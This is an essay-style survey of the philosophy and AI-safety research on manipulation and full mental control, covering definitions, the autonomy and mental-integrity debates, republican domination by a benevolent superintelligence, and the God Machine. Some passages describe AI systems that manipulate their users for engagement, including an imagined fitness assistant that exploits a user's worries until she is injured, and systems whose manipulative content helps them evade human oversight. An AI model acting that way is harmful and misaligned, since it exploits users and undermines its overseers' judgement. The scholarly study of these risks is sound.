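# AI systems that could fully control human mental states: whether they would be safe, and whether such control could be right

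## What it would mean to control a person's mind

An AI system with full control over human mental states could set what a person believes, wants and feels. Philosophers have long used imagined cases of mind control in arguments about free will, and more recently they have studied everyday manipulation by friends, advertisers and politicians. AI researchers ask whether chatbots and recommender systems, the programs that choose what appears in a social media feed, could learn from people's reactions how to change them. People disagree about whether a system with power over minds could be safe, and about whether anyone could rightly use it on another person. Both disputes depend on a few words that people use loosely in ordinary speech.

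### Influence, persuasion, manipulation and coercion

A mental state is a belief, preference, emotion, mood or intention that a person has at a given time. Influence is any effect on a person's mental states, good or bad, by any route. Bezou-Vrakatseli, Brückner and Thorburn (2023) define it just as broadly in *SHAPE*, a framework for judging when influence is unethical. They say that one agent influences another whenever its action causes a change in the other. Every conversation involves influence in this sense, so the fact that a system influences people is not in itself an objection to it. *SHAPE* treats influence as acceptable unless it has some further property that makes it wrongful.

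Rational persuasion is the kind of influence people object to least. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes it as offering facts and reasons, which persuade only if they survive the other person's scrutiny. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an AI assistant that gets its user to exercise by explaining the benefits for the heart. It adds that even good reasons can lead someone into harm.

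Manipulation is influence that works by evading or exploiting a person's reasoning instead of engaging it. Philosophers disagree about the details, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most of their accounts into three families. Some writers hold that manipulation bypasses reason, as subliminal advertising would if it worked the way people imagine. Others describe it as trickery that induces a faulty mental state, such as a false belief or the unfounded suspicion Iago plants in Othello. A third group describes it as pressure that falls short of force, such as nagging or sulking. No single family covers every case, since a teenager can nag for a new phone without tricking anyone, and a person can lie without applying pressure. Many accounts treat deception, which means deliberately causing a false belief, as a special case of manipulation.

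Coercion works on a person's options. *The Enforcement Approach to Coercion* (Anderson, 2010) traces the usual account to the philosopher Robert Nozick, who in 1969 tied coercion to threats that put pressure on another's will. A robbery victim who hands over her wallet may be reasoning perfectly well, since the robber has left her no acceptable alternative. She still wants to keep the money, and most of her other desires are unchanged too. Someone who could control her desires could make her want to hand over the wallet, without any threat.

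Full mental control is the power to bring about any chosen mental state in a person reliably, even if the person resists. The closest concept in philosophy is what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls global manipulation, the radical reprogramming of all or most of someone's mental states. Writers on free will usually imagine a supernatural being or an engineer working directly on the brain doing this, and the common judgement is that the victim loses free will. Unlike global manipulation, which is an act, full mental control is a power that its holder might never use, or might use only once, to remove a single phobia at the sufferer's request.

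### Four scales from influence to control

Nyholm (2022) observes in *A new control problem?* that control can be more or less direct and more or less robust. For example, a skilled driver can keep control of a car in bad weather or when tired, while a weaker driver may manage only on a good day. Control also has several dimensions, including how closely a thing follows one's wishes, how precisely one can steer it and whether one can stop it.

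Applied to minds, these ideas suggest four scales. Reliability is how often the influencer produces the intended state, across different people and circumstances. Range is how many kinds of state the influencer can set. Resistance is whether the person can refuse or throw off the effect. Knowledge is whether the person is aware of the influence. Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues distinguish between not knowing that another party means to influence you and not knowing how it does so. Five cases fall at different places on these scales.

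| Case | How reliably does the intended state result? | How many kinds of state? | Can the person resist? | Does the person know? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A teacher | Varies with pupil and subject | Many, chiefly beliefs and interests | Yes, by doubting or by not listening | Yes, for the most part |
| An advertisement | Seldom, for any one viewer | Few: a want, an association | Usually | The aim, yes; the method, often not |
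| A sedative | Highly, at a sufficient dose | Few: calm, drowsiness | Hardly, after taking it | Yes, unless someone hides it in a drink |
| A chatbot tuned to keep its user talking | Unevenly | Potentially many | Yes, by leaving, which may take effort | In part |
| A device that sets mood directly | Highly, by supposition | One | No, by supposition | Depends on who operates it |

Teaching shows why strong influence can be harmless. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) discusses software that chooses the order of maths exercises so that pupils learn more. The software's purpose is to change what pupils believe, and a pupil can ask for that.

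The economist John Kenneth Galbraith compared the target of advertising to a man whom demons fill with a passion for silk shirts one day and orange squash the next. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Michael Phillips later assembled a large body of evidence that critics vastly overestimate advertising's power. They disagree about how reliably advertising works, and neither answer would change anyone's view of what the advertiser intends.

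How the chatbot influences its user depends largely on what its training rewards. Gabriel and colleagues imagine a fitness assistant trained to maximise engagement. It might omit the risks of too much exercise, or exploit the user's worries about her body, until she injures herself. She may know that the company wants her attention without knowing how the software gets it. Conversation can affect almost any belief or feeling, so the chatbot's influence could be wide-ranging, but how much actual chatbots change people has to be tested by experiment.

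The sedative and the mood device have strengths that the chatbot lacks. Nyholm notes that a person in a bad mood cannot simply will herself into a good one. She can put on some jazz, go for a run in the forest or drink hot chocolate, but these may not work. The imagined device would change her mood directly, and somebody else might control it. Although it sets only one kind of state, whoever controls a mood also gains some influence over decisions. The encyclopedia's list of everyday manipulative tactics includes putting someone into an emotional state that makes a choice look more fitting than it is.

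Full mental control is at the far end of the scales for reliability, range and resistance. It does not have to be at the far end for knowledge, because the controller could use it openly. But a person's awareness that someone is changing their mind is a belief, and their resolve to resist is an intention, so a controller with unlimited range could set both. The person would then know about the control only as long as the controller allowed it.

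### How researchers define manipulation by AI

Definitions of manipulation written for human manipulators don't fit software well, because a system may manipulate people even if no designer intended it to. Carroll and colleagues organise the possible definitions around incentive, intent, covertness and harm, and each criterion presents a difficulty.

A system has an incentive to change people if doing so increases the reward it receives in training. Researchers can represent this with a causal influence diagram, a graph with nodes for the system's decisions, relevant facts about the world and the quantity that training maximises. Suppose a recommender is trained to maximise total clicks over many weeks. Today's posts alter the user's mental state, which affects tomorrow's clicks. The diagram therefore has a path from the system's decisions through the user's mental state to its reward, and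 this path represents the incentive. A system can have this incentive without manipulating anyone, because it may never learn to act on it if it lacks data or training. Manipulation can also occur without the incentive, since an untrained system acting at random has a tiny chance of manipulating a person with great skill.

Intent is meant to pick out systems that regularly act on such incentives. For Carroll and colleagues, a system intends a behaviour if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective, which does not require the system to have a mind. On one proposal they review, an action is intentional if the system performed it, had alternatives, and chose something at least as good as any of them according to its own model of the world and its own goals. Researchers cannot directly inspect a language model's model of the world or its goals,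 and they have not agreed on how to measure intent without doing so. But if the definition of manipulation left out intent, a system that did something covert and harmful once, while trying out actions at random, would count as a manipulator.

Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is trying to change her. Carroll and colleagues think it probably has to be part of any definition of manipulation. They argue that someone who knows about the influence has been persuaded if she assents to it and coerced if she does not. But it is hard to specify what the person must be unaware of. It might be the system's existence, how its makers trained it, or how it picks its outputs, and on the stricter readings most software is covert to most of its users. A teenager who nags his parents is also hard to classify this way. He hides nothing, yet calling him coercive seems wrong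 because his parents have a perfectly acceptable alternative to giving in. Gabriel and colleagues treat covertness as a common mark of manipulation but neither necessary nor sufficient for it, which fits such cases better.

On a definition that Carroll and colleagues cite, an action harms a person if she would have been better off on balance without it. Judging harm therefore requires knowing how she would have fared otherwise, but people's views and tastes change all the time even when nobody is manipulating them. For a recommender, it is also unclear whether the alternative is posts in order of time, a competitor's feed, or no feed at all. If users left to themselves would have become more polarised, deciding whether a system harmed them by preventing this requires a value judgement that can't be derived from measurements.

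Later work selects from the four. *CogManip* (2026), a test of manipulative behaviour in language models, draws on Carroll and colleagues for a definition that includes strategy and covertness but not harm. Akbulut and colleagues keep harm but divide it into process harm and outcome harm. Process harm lies in the attempt to bypass someone's reasoning, whatever the result. Outcome harm occurs only if the attempt changes what the person believes or does in a way that is bad for them.

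None of this was designed for full mental control. Suppose a person knowingly agrees to let a system implant a belief that will do her good. The classification just described would count this as persuasion because she is aware of it and agrees to it, even though the system has given her no reason to think the belief is true. An account that defines manipulation as bypassing reason would count it as manipulation. Deciding whether to call such a use "manipulation" therefore cannot settle whether it is acceptable.

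### Alignment and oversight

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what people want or value. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that if people cannot interfere effectively with a machine once it is running, they had better be sure that its purpose is the one they really want. Nyholm also cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell's comparison with King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and found that his food did too.

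Oversight is people's ability to judge what a system does and to correct or stop it. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) uses "control" for almost the same thing, so in much writing on AI safety the word refers to people controlling machines, the reverse of mental control. A system with power over mental states could alter both the wants that alignment takes as its target and the judgement that oversight relies on. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) mentions a modest version of this, in which manipulative content helps AI systems evade oversight. People might also lose control without any machine gaining it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) makes the general argument that sufficient disruption by AI is enough to cause this, and a system that only muddled its overseers' thinking would seem to be an example.

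### Danger, wrong and present fact

Discussions of AI and mental control often conflate three questions: whether having the power to control minds is dangerous, whether using it wrongs someone, and whether any existing system has it.

How dangerous such a system is depends on who holds the power, what they or the system aim to do, how well they understand it, and whether anyone can stop them. Because danger concerns what might happen, a system may be dangerous to keep even if it has never been used on anyone.

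Using a system with a flawless safety record could still wrong someone, because that depends on what one party owes another. Even if the procedure went exactly as planned and left the person happier, she might still have a grievance. Theories of autonomy (governing one's life by one's own motives) try to explain why. Showing that some use would be permissible also doesn't show that the power is safe to build, since the next user may have different aims.

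Whether such a system exists is an empirical question, but measuring how manipulatively a model behaves is different from measuring its power over minds. Akbulut and colleagues ran experiments with 10,101 participants and recorded both how often a model used manipulative cues and how much people's beliefs and behaviour changed. The frequency of the cues did not consistently predict the change, which also included any effect of honest argument. Flattery and guilt-tripping throughout a transcript are therefore weak evidence that a model controls anybody, and their absence does not show that the model had no influence on its user.

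## The view that controlling a mind wrongs the person even if it helps them

Many people think that anyone who takes control of another person's mind wrongs that person, even if the change does them good. On this view, someone who woke up less anxious because of a secret procedure would have a complaint against whoever carried it out. Defenders of the view can accept that a grave enough emergency would justify control and still hold that the person has a complaint, just as a neighbour who rightly breaks a window to put out a fire still owes the householder an explanation. Philosophers have tried to explain why someone who is better off would have any complaint by appealing to autonomy, to a right over one's own mind, and to what it is to live under another's power.

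### Autonomy and the origin of desires

A theory of autonomy has to explain what makes a motive a person's own. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave an influential answer, based on how a person's desires fit together, in a 1971 essay that Watson (1982) included in the anthology *Free Will*. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as take a drug. A second-order desire is a desire about one's desires. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats addicts and wants to feel their craving to understand them, but does not want to take the drug. A person who also wants a particular desire to be the one that moves them to act has a second-order volition. Frankfurt calls the desire that actually moves someone their will, and he holds that a person's will is free when it is the will they want.

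He illustrates this with two addicts who have the same craving and always give in to it. One, the unwilling addict, also wants to stay off the drug and wants that desire to win. When he takes the drug, he can truthfully say that the force moving him is not his own. The other, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, never cares which of his desires moves him.

Frankfurt's theory explains what is wrong with some mind control, because a controller who gave someone a craving she rejected would put her in the unwilling addict's position. But a controller could also remove the unwilling addict's craving while he sleeps, without asking him. He would wake with the will he wanted, so by Frankfurt's test the controller would have made him freer. If autonomy depends only on how a person's desires fit together, it seems to be a reason in favour of removing the craving.

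Total control raises a worse problem, because a controller who can install a desire can also install the wish to be moved by it. Someone given both a desire to obey and full approval of that desire would pass Frankfurt's test. Watson makes this point in his introduction by asking whether the citizens of *Brave New World*, Aldous Huxley's novel about a state that conditions people to love their place in it, might have effective second-order volitions. He also argues that higher-order desires are simply more desires, with no special authority unless the person identifies with them in turn. Frankfurt's answer to the threat of an endless series is that a person who commits herself decisively to a desire has settled every further question about whether she wants to want it. But decisiveness is also a mental state, so a controller with unlimited range could produce it.

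Frankfurt accepted this consequence. *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1* (De Marco and Cyr, 2024), a survey of the debate, quotes a later passage in which he holds that how autonomous a choice is does not depend on where the conditions that led to it came from. The position is consistent, but it implies that a contented person whose mind was produced by total control is as autonomous as anybody else.

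Historical theories of autonomy avoid this result because they make autonomy depend on how a desire arose. John Christman proposed in 1991 that a desire is a person's own if she did not resist its development, or would not have resisted had she attended to it, provided that nothing was impairing her reflection at the time. A woman's new desire to obey fails this test if she would have resisted it had she watched it develop, even if she now enjoys obeying. On Alfred Mele's theory, a person's values are not autonomously hers if the process that produced them bypassed her capacities for controlling her mental life, she cannot shed them, and she did not arrange the process herself.

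Mele's best-known cases show what a theory of moral responsibility gains by considering a person's history. Chuck enjoys killing people. When he was younger he had mixed feelings about his cruelty, so he deliberately trained himself to be wholehearted about it, and one day he stalks and kills a homeless man. Sally is one of the kindest people on earth. While she sleeps, a team of psychologists erases her values and implants Chuck's, leaving her memories intact. She wakes with a surprising desire to kill her neighbour George, reflects on it, finds that it fits her values perfectly, and kills him. When they act, Sally's desires fit together much as Chuck's do. Yet De Marco and Cyr report that many people judge Chuck morally responsible for his killing and Sally not. A historical theory can distinguish the two cases, unlike a theory based only on how a person's desires fit together at the time.

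The cases are about responsibility, so they must be used carefully in an argument about autonomy. John Martin Fischer has suggested that people are reacting to a loss of autonomy when they consider manipulated killers, and he thinks people can be responsible without being autonomous. If he is right, Sally may deserve blame for killing George even though the psychologists took away her autonomy, and a defender of the view needs only that loss of autonomy. Mele also describes the reverse case, in which the psychologists give Chuck Sally's values and he does charitable deeds that he could not have contemplated the day before. Many people would give him no credit for them. This case matters more for helpful mind control, because the change is a moral improvement and the deeds still do not seem to be Chuck's.

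Two further cases show the limits of the historical theories. In one, which comes from Mele, a goddess named Diana wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She lives in a deterministic universe, where the past and the laws of nature allow only one future, and she knows both. She creates a fertilised egg that will grow into Ernie, knowing that he will one day bring the event about. Many people think Ernie is not responsible for the act. But Diana cannot have bypassed his capacities, because he had none when she created him. A historical theorist can reply that Ernie is autonomous, and that Diana's purpose is what seems sinister. This is plausible, because his life from birth onwards is like anyone else's in such a universe, but it means accepting that someone can plan another person's whole life without taking away that person's autonomy.

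In the other case, a freak electromagnetic storm does to a woman called Natalie exactly what the psychologists did to Sally. On a historical theory, Natalie has lost as much autonomy as Sally, because her new values came to her by no better route. But nobody has wronged Natalie, so the loss of autonomy can't by itself explain why Sally has a complaint. To explain that, we need some claim that Sally holds against other people.

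### A right over one's own mind

Douglas and Forsberg (2021), in *Three Rationales for a Legal Right to Mental Integrity*, look for such a claim by analogy with the body. They imagine an intruder who enters your bedroom while you sleep and injects you with a little sterile saline, which has no noticeable effect. The intruder has wronged you, and more seriously than if he had only entered the room. A right to bodily integrity, which protects against significant interference with one's body without consent, would explain why. Douglas and Forsberg ask whether people should have a matching right over their minds. They mean a legal right, but they support it with moral reasons, some of which they say could also support a moral right. They do not claim that the case ultimately succeeds.

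Part of the case rests on two examples. In the first, a barista thinks a regular customer looks low and slips a mild, short-acting antidepressant into his coffee, which lifts his mood for a few hours. In the second, the customer looks wheezy, and she slips in a mild asthma drug, which helps him breathe. Both drugs enter his body in the same way and do him good. Douglas and Forsberg find giving him the antidepressant more seriously wrong, or at least wrong in a different way, and they suggest that the barista has breached an additional duty not to interfere with his mind.

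Douglas and Forsberg also describe a housemate who notices that your leg has been sore since you ran a half-marathon. She sneaks into your room and holds magnets just above your scalp to dull the pain through transcranial magnetic stimulation. She never touches you, and you hurt less over the following days. It seems clear to them that she has acted wrongly. But this example isolates the mental interference less well than the barista's does, because sneaking into a bedroom is already a wrong, as the saline example showed. Hypnotising someone against their will avoids that problem. It changes the body only in the way every mental change does, and nobody would object to it for that reason.

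Another argument is that each of the main grounds philosophers give for a right to bodily integrity seems to cover the mind as well. Some base this right on self-ownership, others on a personal sovereignty like a state's over its territory, and others on people's interest in controlling their own lives. Most current theories of what a person is make the mind more central than the body, so someone who accepts that people own their kidneys will find it hard to deny that they own their beliefs.

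Christoph Bublitz and Reinhard Merkel, two legal scholars who defend a right to mental self-determination, think it obvious that governments may not alter citizens' desires, and infer that citizens must have a right against it. Douglas and Forsberg reply that this inference is hasty. Perhaps governments should keep out of people's minds simply because they would usually do more harm than good, which would explain the prohibition without any right. The two explanations lead to the same conclusion in nearly every real case, but differ when the interference helps. If the barista's customer has a complaint even though the drug was safe and his afternoon was pleasant, his complaint does not seem to come from a tendency to cause harm. A sceptic can answer that people recoil from the example because they can't help thinking of drugs that go wrong. Such examples cannot settle whether the sceptic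 is right, since readers may keep their ordinary fears even when asked to set them aside.

A right against every unwanted influence would be absurd, so Douglas and Forsberg limit the right by the size of the effect and the means used. Waving a hand near someone's arm so that the hairs quiver does not infringe her bodily integrity, because the effect is too slight. Telling her a story so disgusting that she retches does not infringe it either, although spiking her drink to make her retch would. The same limits apply to influence on the mind. A good argument may change a person a great deal, but whoever offers it probably does not need permission. Douglas and Forsberg leave exactly how large an effect must be and which means count to later work.

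With these limits, secretly removing the unwilling addict's craving violates the right, because the change is large, he has not agreed to it, and the controller used no argument. He has a complaint even though he has the will he wanted, a conclusion that Frankfurt's theory could not support.

Cassinadri (2025), in *The Right to Mental Integrity*, argues for a narrower right, which an interference violates only if it is significant, lacks the person's informed consent, bypasses her reasoning and causes mental harm. The harm may be pain, distress or the loss of some mental capacity. Without such limits, Cassinadri argues, a right to control one's mental states would be violated all the time. For example, wearing perfume affects other people's moods without their consent, but this is harmless. It would not be harmless for a chemist to wear a perfume that made everyone fall in love with him.

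If only harmful interference can violate mental integrity, helpful control does not violate it. Cassinadri discusses a man called Lucien. One manipulator makes him gloomy in his dreams, and a second then cheers him up. Only the gloom is harmful, so only the first manipulator violates Lucien's mental integrity. By the same reasoning, the barista's antidepressant would not violate it, and neither would removing the addict's craving, if all went well. Cassinadri allows that such acts may still be wrong, but he assesses them under a separate right, cognitive liberty, which protects a person's control over her own mental states whether or not the interference harms her. In his terms, an objection to helpful control should therefore appeal to cognitive liberty.

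Even on the narrow definition, help can turn into harm if it goes on long enough. Cassinadri imagines a patient with an electrode in his brain and a handheld device for adjusting the current. A spy who briefly takes the device and changes nothing violates the patient's cognitive liberty but has not yet harmed him mentally. If the patient is without the device for long, he loses something his mental wellbeing depends on, and the spy has then violated his mental integrity too. A benevolent controller who permanently took over a person's moods would be in a similar position, because each adjustment might be pleasant while the person gradually lost her own ability to manage her feelings.

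Cassinadri thinks that nobody may give up this basic ability to control their own mind, because losing it would violate human dignity. He thinks people may compromise on other parts of mental integrity. A patient, for example, may accept a slight change of personality in exchange for relief from illness. Others doubt whether a lack of consent belongs in the definition. That dispute does not affect the cases of the addict and the barista's customer, since neither consented.

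### Living under another's power

Rights over the mind forbid interference, but a person might also object to somebody's having the power to interfere, even if they never use it. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, makes this objection to superintelligent AI, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human intelligence in almost every field. Much of the writing on the subject is about how to make such a system care about human beings. Sparrow thinks this effort misses the point, because people would still be in the power of an AI that cared about them, as pets are in the power of kind owners.

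He relies on the republican theory of freedom developed by the philosopher Philip Pettit. According to Pettit, one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary when nothing forces the interfering party to consider the interests and opinions of the people affected. A democratic government constantly interferes with its citizens, but its power is compatible with their freedom because they can contest its decisions in public argument and, as a last resort, overthrow it. A benevolent dictator may treat his subjects better than any parliament would, but they are still unfree because they can do as they like only for as long as he allows it.

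Some might reply that people would have nothing to fear from an AI that never wanted to act against their interests. Sparrow admits that this case pushes republican ideas about liberty to their limits, but he still thinks people would be unfree, because the AI could harm them if it wanted to. They would be free only if the AI could not act against them, presumably because its design made it incapable of wanting to. He doubts that anyone could build such limits into a superintelligence. He also warns that an AI with a fixed idea of human interests might keep it after people's own ideas had changed.

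People who reject this argument usually have a different conception of freedom. If freedom means that nobody is stopping you, then a power that its holder will certainly never use doesn't make you less free. The republican answers that a person who must rely on another's goodwill has a lower standing, and that she will tend to flatter her superior and guess at its wishes. Sparrow points out that many women and employees know this from experience. His examples are persuasive because real bosses sometimes mistreat their employees. It is harder to say what an employee would lack if she had proof that her boss never could. Another objection is that almost everyone has some power to interfere with others, as a passer-by could trip a stranger. A republican can reply that the police and the courts can hold the passer-by to account, whereas by hypothesis no one can do the same to a superintelligence.

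Sparrow writes about AI with superior power of any kind, and power over minds makes the problem he describes worse. Citizens keep a government in check because they may refuse to be convinced. A controller could convince them directly, and they would then have nothing to contest. Pettit also offers an everyday sign of freedom, the eyeball test. People who are free of domination can look one another in the eye without fear or flattery. The test assumes that people generally know where they stand with others. A mental controller could make its subjects feel confident and equal, so they would pass the test while completely in its power.

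Domination explains why someone might object to a controller that has not yet done anything, but it is less useful for explaining an objection to a single act of control. Suppose a machine could only remove the unwilling addict's craving, and it broke permanently afterwards. He would then be under nobody's power, so any complaint he still had would have to be about what the machine did to his mind.

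### The objection that everyone shapes everyone

Parents give their children a language, a religion or lack of one, manners and fears without asking them, and schools and advertisers shape people's minds in similar ways. If shaping a mind without consent wrongs the person, then it seems that parents wrong their children by raising them. A defender of the view who thinks parents do no wrong needs to explain why a machine that produced the same beliefs and desires would be worse.

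The philosopher Neil Levy has turned this thought into what he calls the parity principle, which holds that the moral difference between interventions in a mind lies in how they affect the person, not in the means used. In *Rethinking neuroethics in the light of the extended mind thesis*, he supports a related claim with the theory that mental states can extend beyond the skull, for instance into a notebook that someone relies on to remember things. If part of a mind can lie outside the head, then interventions in the brain are not especially troubling just because they are internal. Many people reject this theory. *Neuroethics and the Ethical Parity Principle* (2014) criticises the version of the principle that depends on it and substantially modifies the other version. But the challenge about upbringing rests only on the assumption that two people in the same state of mind are equally well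 or badly off, however they got there, so it does not depend on the theory of extended minds.

A series of cases by the philosopher Derk Pereboom challenges any attempt to distinguish the machine's influence from the parents'. In each case, Professor Plum decides to kill White for selfish reasons. In the first, neuroscientists press a button that makes his reasoning strongly egoistic just before he deliberates. In the second, they have programmed him in advance. In the third, he grows up in an egoistic society that instils the same tendencies in him, and in the fourth, he is an ordinary man in a deterministic universe. Pereboom argues that no difference between neighbouring cases affects Plum's responsibility, and concludes that the last Plum is no more responsible than the first. Michael McKenna reasons in the opposite direction, arguing that an open-minded person should be undecided about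 whether the ordinary Plum is responsible, and should therefore be undecided about the Plum in the first case too.

The series damages the view about wronging less than it seems to, because it compares how responsible the various Plums are, not whether anyone has wronged them. Natalie and Sally were equally changed, but only Sally had someone to resent. A society that raised a boy to be ready to kill for gain would arguably wrong him as well as his victims. Ordinary moral judgements already reflect this to some extent. Talbert (2009), in *Implanted Desires, Self-Formation and Blame*, observes that novelists often soften our feelings towards an unlikable character by showing what formed him.

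Levy's principle is also weaker than the objection that people sometimes build on it. It implies that similar effects deserve similar treatment, whatever the method. This does not justify controlling minds. If an advertisement could do to its viewers what the psychologists did to Sally, the advertisement would be just as wrong. And if total control leaves a person unable to revise what she believes and wants, Levy can count that effect against it. His principle conflicts only with the view that intervening directly in the brain is wrong in itself.

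### Replies to the objection

Bublitz and Merkel think it matters how a mind is changed. They distinguish direct interventions, such as drugs and electrodes, from indirect ones, which reach the mind through the senses. Someone who hears a sales pitch can notice it, ignore parts of it, think it over and resist it. She has no such opportunity with a drug, so the resulting state is less under her control and reflects less of who she is.

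Whether an influence acts directly on the brain is a poor guide to whether it wrongs the person. Cassinadri describes a possible device that records a message from one person's brain and delivers it straight to another's. The message doesn't pass through the eyes or ears, but the receiver can still consider and reject it. Subliminal images do arrive through the eyes but, if they work at all, give the viewer nothing to consider. Cassinadri therefore drops directness and asks whether the influence bypasses the person's reasoning. This concedes a good part of Levy's position, since it no longer matters whether the influence acts inside or outside the skull. It remains disputed whether bypassing reasoning is a fault in the means or simply one of the effects on the person that Levy already counts.

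Asking whether an influence bypasses reasoning distinguishes a good teacher from Sally's psychologists, but it works less well for small children, who have little reasoning to bypass. A toddler who learns to fear dogs from his mother's flinching has weighed no evidence. The better defence of parents is that someone has to bring up an infant, which will shape him whatever they do, and a decent upbringing gives him the ability to think for himself and later reject much of what he learned. An adult already has her own values, and a would-be controller can leave her alone. On this reasoning, an upbringing that stunted a child's capacity to question it would wrong him, which many people already believe about indoctrination.

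Advertising is a harder case because much of it does bypass the customer's reasoning. Defenders of the view can accept that some ordinary influence is wrong. Douglas and Forsberg think a right to mental integrity might forbid randomised rewards in computer games, endless newsfeeds, and even cafeterias that put the healthy food at eye level. This makes the view more demanding than it first appeared. To limit what it forbids, Douglas has proposed judging how serious an interference is by how many mental states it affects, how central they are, and how large and lasting the change is. Critics object that these criteria do not set a clear threshold. That objection is reasonable for cafeterias, but a power to rewrite a person's whole set of values would exceed any threshold that anyone has suggested.

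Another reply is that people can resist advertisements but not control. This difference explains why control is more frightening, but irresistibility alone does not make an influence wrong. A reader who follows a proof that there is no largest prime number can't choose to go on doubting it, yet the mathematician has not wronged her. An influence can also be wrong without being irresistible. The barista's drug was mild, and a customer determined to stay gloomy might have done so. Irresistibility seems to worsen an interference that already bypasses reasoning, because it removes the person's last means of keeping her old state of mind.

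The remaining reply is that people can question or reject other influences afterwards. A teenager can quarrel with his parents' religion and leave it at eighteen. Advertisers contradict one another, and customers complain. Even someone whose values change abruptly, as some religious converts and new parents report, can talk it over with old friends and come to regret it. Under full mental control, the controller can prevent both the regret and the complaint. This is a real difference between control and upbringing, and it fits Sparrow's argument, because on Pettit's theory the chance to contest a decision keeps power from being arbitrary.

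However, the chance to answer back does not cover every case. Suppose the barista confesses at lunchtime, apologises and promises never to do it again. Her customer can now answer back and take his business elsewhere, but he still has a complaint about what she did that morning.

The unwilling addict's complaint is harder to defend. His craving did not respond to his reasoning, so a controller who removed it has arguably given his reasoning more scope. He can argue with the controller the next day, and could even ask to have the craving restored. But he can still object that someone else decided what would happen in his mind. A defender of the view will say that this is enough to wrong him, just as the barista wronged the wheezy customer by treating his asthma without asking. Someone who thinks the addict has no complaint must either deny that the wheezy customer has one or explain why people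 have more say over their lungs than over their cravings. Accepting the addict's complaint doesn't settle how much it weighs against the good that control could do. That good might go to one addict or, in the case of the God Machine, an imagined computer that stops people from forming murderous intentions, to everyone they might have killed.

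## The view that such control can be justified by the good it does

The philosophers Savulescu and Persson (2012) defend a limited use of mental control in *Moral Enhancement, Freedom and the God Machine*, using a story set in 2050. In the story, scientists alter the genes of human embryos so that each neuron signals when it fires and responds to outside commands. A worldwide network carries these signals to the God Machine, a powerful self-learning computer. The machine monitors everyone's thoughts, beliefs, desires and intentions, and it can change them within nanoseconds without anyone noticing.

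Its builders designed it to act only when the harm to some sentient being would pass a set threshold. If someone forms the intention to murder and is certain to act on it, the machine intervenes and he "changes his mind". It ignores lesser wrongs such as small lies and infidelity. By 2050 it rarely has to intervene, because people have also undergone moral enhancement (here, biomedical and other treatment that strengthens their altruism and sense of justice) and almost never choose to do wrong.

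The threshold is there because Persson and Savulescu (2016), in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, regard any interference with a person's freedom as bad in itself, so that only preventing a worse evil, such as murder, torture or rape, can justify it. They do not expect anyone to build the machine in the foreseeable future, if ever. They imagined it to test whether people who recoil from it have a good reason to.

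### A mechanism that never has to act

Someone might object that nobody under the machine could deserve credit for behaving well. Persson and Savulescu answer with a case based on a paper that Harry Frankfurt published in 1969. Suppose you weigh the reasons for and against an action and decide to do the right thing. Your brain contains a mechanism that would have forced this decision on you if you had been about to choose wrongly. You chose well unaided, so the mechanism did nothing. Persson and Savulescu think you deserve as much praise as someone without the mechanism, because you decided for the same reasons. If they are right, the principle of alternate possibilities is false, since it holds that a person is responsible for an action only if she could have done otherwise.

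The God Machine is a mechanism of this kind for anyone who would never have murdered, and their decency is still their own. The case does not apply to the few people whom the machine stops, and Savulescu and Persson accept that those people lose some freedom.

The bioethicist John Harris, one of Persson and Savulescu's most persistent critics, compares the situation to sitting in a room without knowing that someone has locked the door. You are not free to leave. Persson and Savulescu reply that you still stay freely, as long as you want to stay and never try the door. Both claims can be true. John Locke, whose locked room is the model for such cases, held that the man inside stays voluntarily but is not at liberty to go.

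In *Moral Blindness*, Harris (2016) adds cases in which people lose options they never try to use. In one, officials cancel your passport without telling you, and you never travel again. In another, a seriously ill woman hoards painkillers so that she can end her life if she needs to. The God Machine swaps them for sugar pills, but she dies without trying to take them. In a third, the machine erases Harris's Italian while he sleeps, and he never again has reason to speak it. Harris thinks each of these people has lost something.

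These cases are convincing, but they involve options worth having. Persson and Savulescu can agree that people lose an ability when the machine makes murder impossible, but deny that it was worth much. Frankfurt's case supports the claim that good people still deserve credit for acting well. To defend the machine, Persson and Savulescu still have to compare the value of the freedom to do wrong with the suffering of the victims of wrongdoing.

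Young (2020), in *Objections to the God Machine Thought Experiment*, raises a difficulty about praise that Frankfurt's case leaves open. Everyone in the story knows about the machine, but nobody notices when it acts. If a man who hated his brother no longer thinks of killing him, he cannot tell whether he mastered his anger or the machine removed it. He may deserve praise, but neither he nor anyone else has good grounds for giving it. Young also thinks that people ordinarily earn praise for refraining from a terrible act because they know they could have done it. The man in the locked room could deliberate as if the door were open because he didn't know it was locked, but the machine's subjects know about the machine. This is a real drawback, though perhaps a small one, since few people want praise for not committing murder.

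### What the freedom to do wrong is worth

The law already forbids serious crime on pain of punishment, so the God Machine only makes impossible what people were not free to do anyway. *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, a review of the debate, quotes Savulescu and Persson as saying that if this is a loss, the absence of victims outweighs it. It also cites David DeGrazia, who warns against exaggerating the value of freedom, and Bronstein, a sceptic, who asks whether moral perfection is worth so much human autonomy. Bronstein's objection applies better to more ambitious schemes, because the God Machine leaves people free to be selfish, unfaithful and dishonest. One could even defend the machine on grounds of freedom alone, because it would prevent murders, which take away all of the victim's freedom.

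Harris takes his answer from *Paradise Lost*, in which Milton's God says he made human beings able to stand but free to fall. Harris thinks the ability to stand is worthless without the freedom to fall. According to *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle*, he is often inconsistent about why this freedom matters. He claims that autonomy requires it, and also that virtue does. Neither autonomy nor virtue seems to require the freedom to commit every kind of wrong. People under the machine can still steal from shops, so they have plenty of chances to do wrong, and to show virtue by resisting.

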